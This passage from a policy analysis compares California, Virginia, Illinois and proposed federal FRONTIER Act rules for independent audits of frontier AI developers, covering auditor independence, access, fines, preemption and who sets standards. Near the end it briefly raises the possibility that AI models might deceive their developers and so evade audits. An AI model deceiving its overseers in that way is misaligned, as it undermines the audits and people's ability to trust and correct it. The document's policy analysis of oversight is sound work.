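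The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards for assessing AI, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one to recognise systems that went well beyond it. The final law omits the commission. Instead, the agency will study existing standards and convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

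SB 813 may still give companies some reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. This avoids granting a company immunity in exchange for a shallow audit.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors' conduct. From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit covered by the law without registering, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors can't seek or negotiate a job with a company while auditing it. A rule like this would have barred the METR evaluator's job talks with Anthropic. An earlier draft would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company, but the final digest contains no waiting period, so an auditor could apparently start job talks as soon as the audit ends.

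Virginia has done the least. HB 797, which the tracking site FastDemocracy (2026) lists as law from 1 July, directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible. The commission must consider licensing only if it recommends such a framework, so it could comply by advising the state to do nothing (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). The Transparency Coalition describes the law as an order to recommend legislation for licensing auditors, but the text does not require that.

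### The federal bills

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act that combined twice-yearly audits with a three-year freeze on state AI laws. On 23 July they introduced a bill based on one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill, called the FRONTIER Act, has six sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that two House committees received it the same day and lists no further action as of early September. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

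The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up two kinds of audit. A large developer would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safety measures were good enough, and to report at least every six months. A developer would count as very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

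A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verification organisations, in place of the independent oversight body that Brundage and colleagues want. Applicants would have to submit their methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. If officials defined independence strictly, they could exclude evaluators that rely on free computing credits or recruit from AI companies, and few others have the necessary skills.

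#### What auditors could see and report

The bill gives auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents, a clear improvement on the Illinois law. It also covers models that a company uses only internally. If Northfell were very large, its verification organisation could ask which models the engineers were using and then test them.

The organisation would send each six-monthly report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't tone down an unfavourable report before the government saw it. It might still argue with the auditors while they were writing. The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days. If federal or participating state officials thought the company had removed too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions, an outside review that METR's work at Anthropic lacked.

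A finding could also expire early. If the organisation learned that its favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have a week to send a supplementary report. This resembles the founding paper's idea of live certification, except that an auditor would judge whether the finding still held, instead of its status changing automatically.

#### Fixes and fines

After each six-monthly report, the company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond to the recommended fixes. The auditors would then have a week to say whether the plan was adequate. But the bill leaves the question of when a fix becomes compulsory to later regulations. Until then, a company might be able to comply by stating honestly and on time that it planned to do nothing.

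The exception is an imminent catastrophic risk, which auditors would have to report to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, a much stronger consequence than a bad report. Ignoring the order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison. Companies could still release a model without asking first, so this differs from the pre-release approval that Brundage thinks will rarely suit AI.

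The maximum fine for ordinary violations is $1 million a day. A company that refused an audit for a year could owe $365 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Auditors would get unusual legal protection. If a catastrophe happened, victims could sue a licensed verification organisation only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Victims could still sue the developer. A careless auditor could lose its licence but would not owe victims damages. The protection also doesn't seem to cover lawsuits by companies over critical reports, though honest auditors may need it most in those cases.

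#### Who would escape?

Both Illinois and the federal bill cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The founding paper uses performance instead, because computing power has become a less reliable guide. The federal bill requires the Under Secretary to keep the threshold under review as training becomes more efficient, but allows only increases. If a dangerous model needed only a tenth of that computing power in 2028, the Under Secretary couldn't lower the threshold to include it.

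Revenue requirements create another gap. A developer with $100 million of revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years would count as large under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A developer with no revenue would escape the audits under both, however much it spent. Safe Superintelligence, which has no revenue, could therefore avoid legal pressure as well as pressure from customers.

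#### What would happen to state laws?

Federal law can override state law (*preemption*). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. The bill doesn't define "new", so Illinois might argue that a requirement from 2026 no longer counts as new. But the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets.

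This is narrower than a freeze on all state AI laws, but it has no end date. States could still protect children, regulate hospitals and banks that use AI, and set conditions for the AI they buy. Illinois could presumably refuse to buy models from developers without a good audit, even if it could no longer require audits by law.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. That aim is reasonable, since separate audits for several states would occupy scarce auditors with similar work. Illinois has also tried to reduce duplication. A developer can comply with the Illinois act by following a federal law that requires equivalent or stricter audits.

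The federal bill's timing is riskier. It sets no separate start date for preemption, so preemption would presumably begin as soon as the bill became law, while the annual audits would be due up to a year later. If a future Congress passed the same text in December 2027, it would cancel the Illinois audits just before they began, and developers would have until December 2028 to hire an auditor.

The six-monthly assessments could take longer to begin. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year to hire a verification organisation after the first one with spare capacity got its licence. If the rules took the full 180 days, the earliest hiring deadline would be about 18 months after the bill passed. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first licence, so a slow or hostile administration could postpone the assessments indefinitely.

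OpenAI voiced support for federal legislation in September 2026, and Anthropic has reportedly drafted a bill. Both have a commercial reason to prefer one national law to many state laws, even if they also believe in audits. AVERI's interest is different, because it wants audits to become both universal and rigorous. Its policy director, Nat Purser, has reservations about continuous auditing, which suggests that AVERI doesn't think more frequent audits are necessarily better.

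### How the laws compare with AVERI's proposal

The federal six-monthly assessment comes closest to what Brundage and colleagues proposed. The Illinois audit has the advantage of being law.

| | Founding paper | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, annual audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers at most about a year behind the best | Over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $500 million revenue in a year | Over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations; over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in three years | Same computing threshold; over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in three years |
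| Frequency | Deep reviews once or twice a year, checks after major events, constant monitoring | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months, plus urgent updates |
| Standard | Company policy, law and industry best practice | Duties in the act, including following the company's framework | The company's framework, which must meet federal minimum rules | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
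| Risks | Misuse, unintended behaviour, security and social harms | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks |
| Access | Grows with assurance level; includes staff from AAL-2 | Necessary materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Auditor | Accredited from AAL-2 | Must show competence | Must show competence | Needs a federal licence |
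| Who chooses the auditor | Wants safeguards against shopping for a lenient one | Company | Company | Company, from those with a licence |

None of these laws specifies how confident the auditor must be. A verification organisation might have AAL-3 access to one subject but only AAL-1 evidence about another. Legislators could require each report to state its assurance level, as the founding paper recommends, without setting the same level for everyone.

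The laws also leave out many of the harms ordinary users face. A parent would learn almost nothing from a clean report under any of them about whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. Legislators may have had good reasons to start with catastrophes, but readers could easily mistake these reports for assessments of a company's overall safety.

### Can a company write its own exam?

Suppose Northfell promises in its framework to "review internal models where appropriate". The auditors learn that the company held one brief meeting about its powerful hacking model and decided no further review was appropriate. They may have to report that Northfell kept its promise. If a competitor promises 40 specific tests on every internal model and completes 39, its auditors will report a failure.

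The hardest objection to the Illinois law is that it fines companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. They can also change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies were already weakening their safety commitments in 2026 without this incentive.

The act does set some outside standards. A company must address all ten subjects, and it can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Because the audit also covers these duties, an auditor could challenge a claim like Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. Anthropic could reply that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, which the act accepts as a defence.

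But these duties don't set a limit on how much risk a company may accept. The act also calls for auditors to recommend ways to comply better, but not ways to improve the framework itself. Auditors could probably offer that advice anyway, though doing so might make the company less likely to hire them again.

#### Should the government set the standard?

A coalition letter in September 2026 demanded that the government set the standards for audits. The argument is that an independent audit wouldn't help much if companies wrote their own standards. A government standard would also let readers compare companies, because every auditor would apply the same rules.

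The FRONTIER Act would partly set a standard. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to write minimum requirements for company frameworks. These could be strict enough to rule out Northfell's vague promise, or could merely specify which headings companies must include. For the largest developers, the bill would also require that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

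That test would be very hard to apply. Suppose a model is likely to bring $200 billion of benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $300 billion and the model fails. Auditors have no reliable way to tell 1% from 3% for a disaster that has never happened. They would also have to forecast the model's economic benefits, which few safety researchers are trained to do.

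The test also allows more danger from a more profitable technology. A model with $400 billion of expected benefits would pass even at a 3% chance of the same disaster. Some people will find that sensible because society accepts risks from useful things, but others will object that the disaster may kill people who don't share in the profits. A fixed limit on risk would avoid this trade-off, though auditors would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster.

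#### The case for flexible standards

Critics of detailed government standards can point out that experts don't yet know what those standards should be. CDT notes little agreement on the main risks or how they might arise. Legislators can also choose the wrong measure and then struggle to change it, as with the computing threshold in these laws.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, makes the fullest argument for flexibility. It argues that acting too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting for better evidence may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to avoid both risks by having companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use the evidence to write better rules.

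This is a good argument for flexible methods, but a weaker one for letting companies decide how safe is safe enough. The "trust" half of SB 53 is also more developed than the "verify" half, since the law doesn't require outside audits of companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues recognise that the law is only a first step, and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. They also identify choices the state must make early, including which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

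Some contributors have since joined companies with a stake in those choices. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who was on the report's advisory group and was an AVERI adviser at its launch, is now at OpenAI. The report discloses both moves and says both men did the work in their previous jobs.

As a compromise, governments could set the results companies must achieve and let auditors choose the tests. For example, a rule could require a company to detect any unauthorised copying of its model weights within a day, without specifying the software. Auditors could try to copy a harmless decoy file and see whether anyone noticed. Such a rule is much harder to write for models that might deceive their developers, so auditors would need more discretion there.

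Under the FRONTIER Act's version of this approach, verification organisations would propose their own methods and the Under Secretary would decide whether those methods were adequate. But companies would still choose among the licensed organisations, so one with less demanding methods than the others could attract most of the business until the Under Secretary noticed.

Preemption makes the quality of the federal standard more important. States could add stricter rules to a federal minimum, but the FRONTIER Act would stop Illinois from doing so even if the federal rules were weak. If Congress doesn't intervene, Illinois will get an early chance to improve its law. Its emergency management agency must publish a report with any recommended changes by 1 January 2029, a year after the audit requirement begins.
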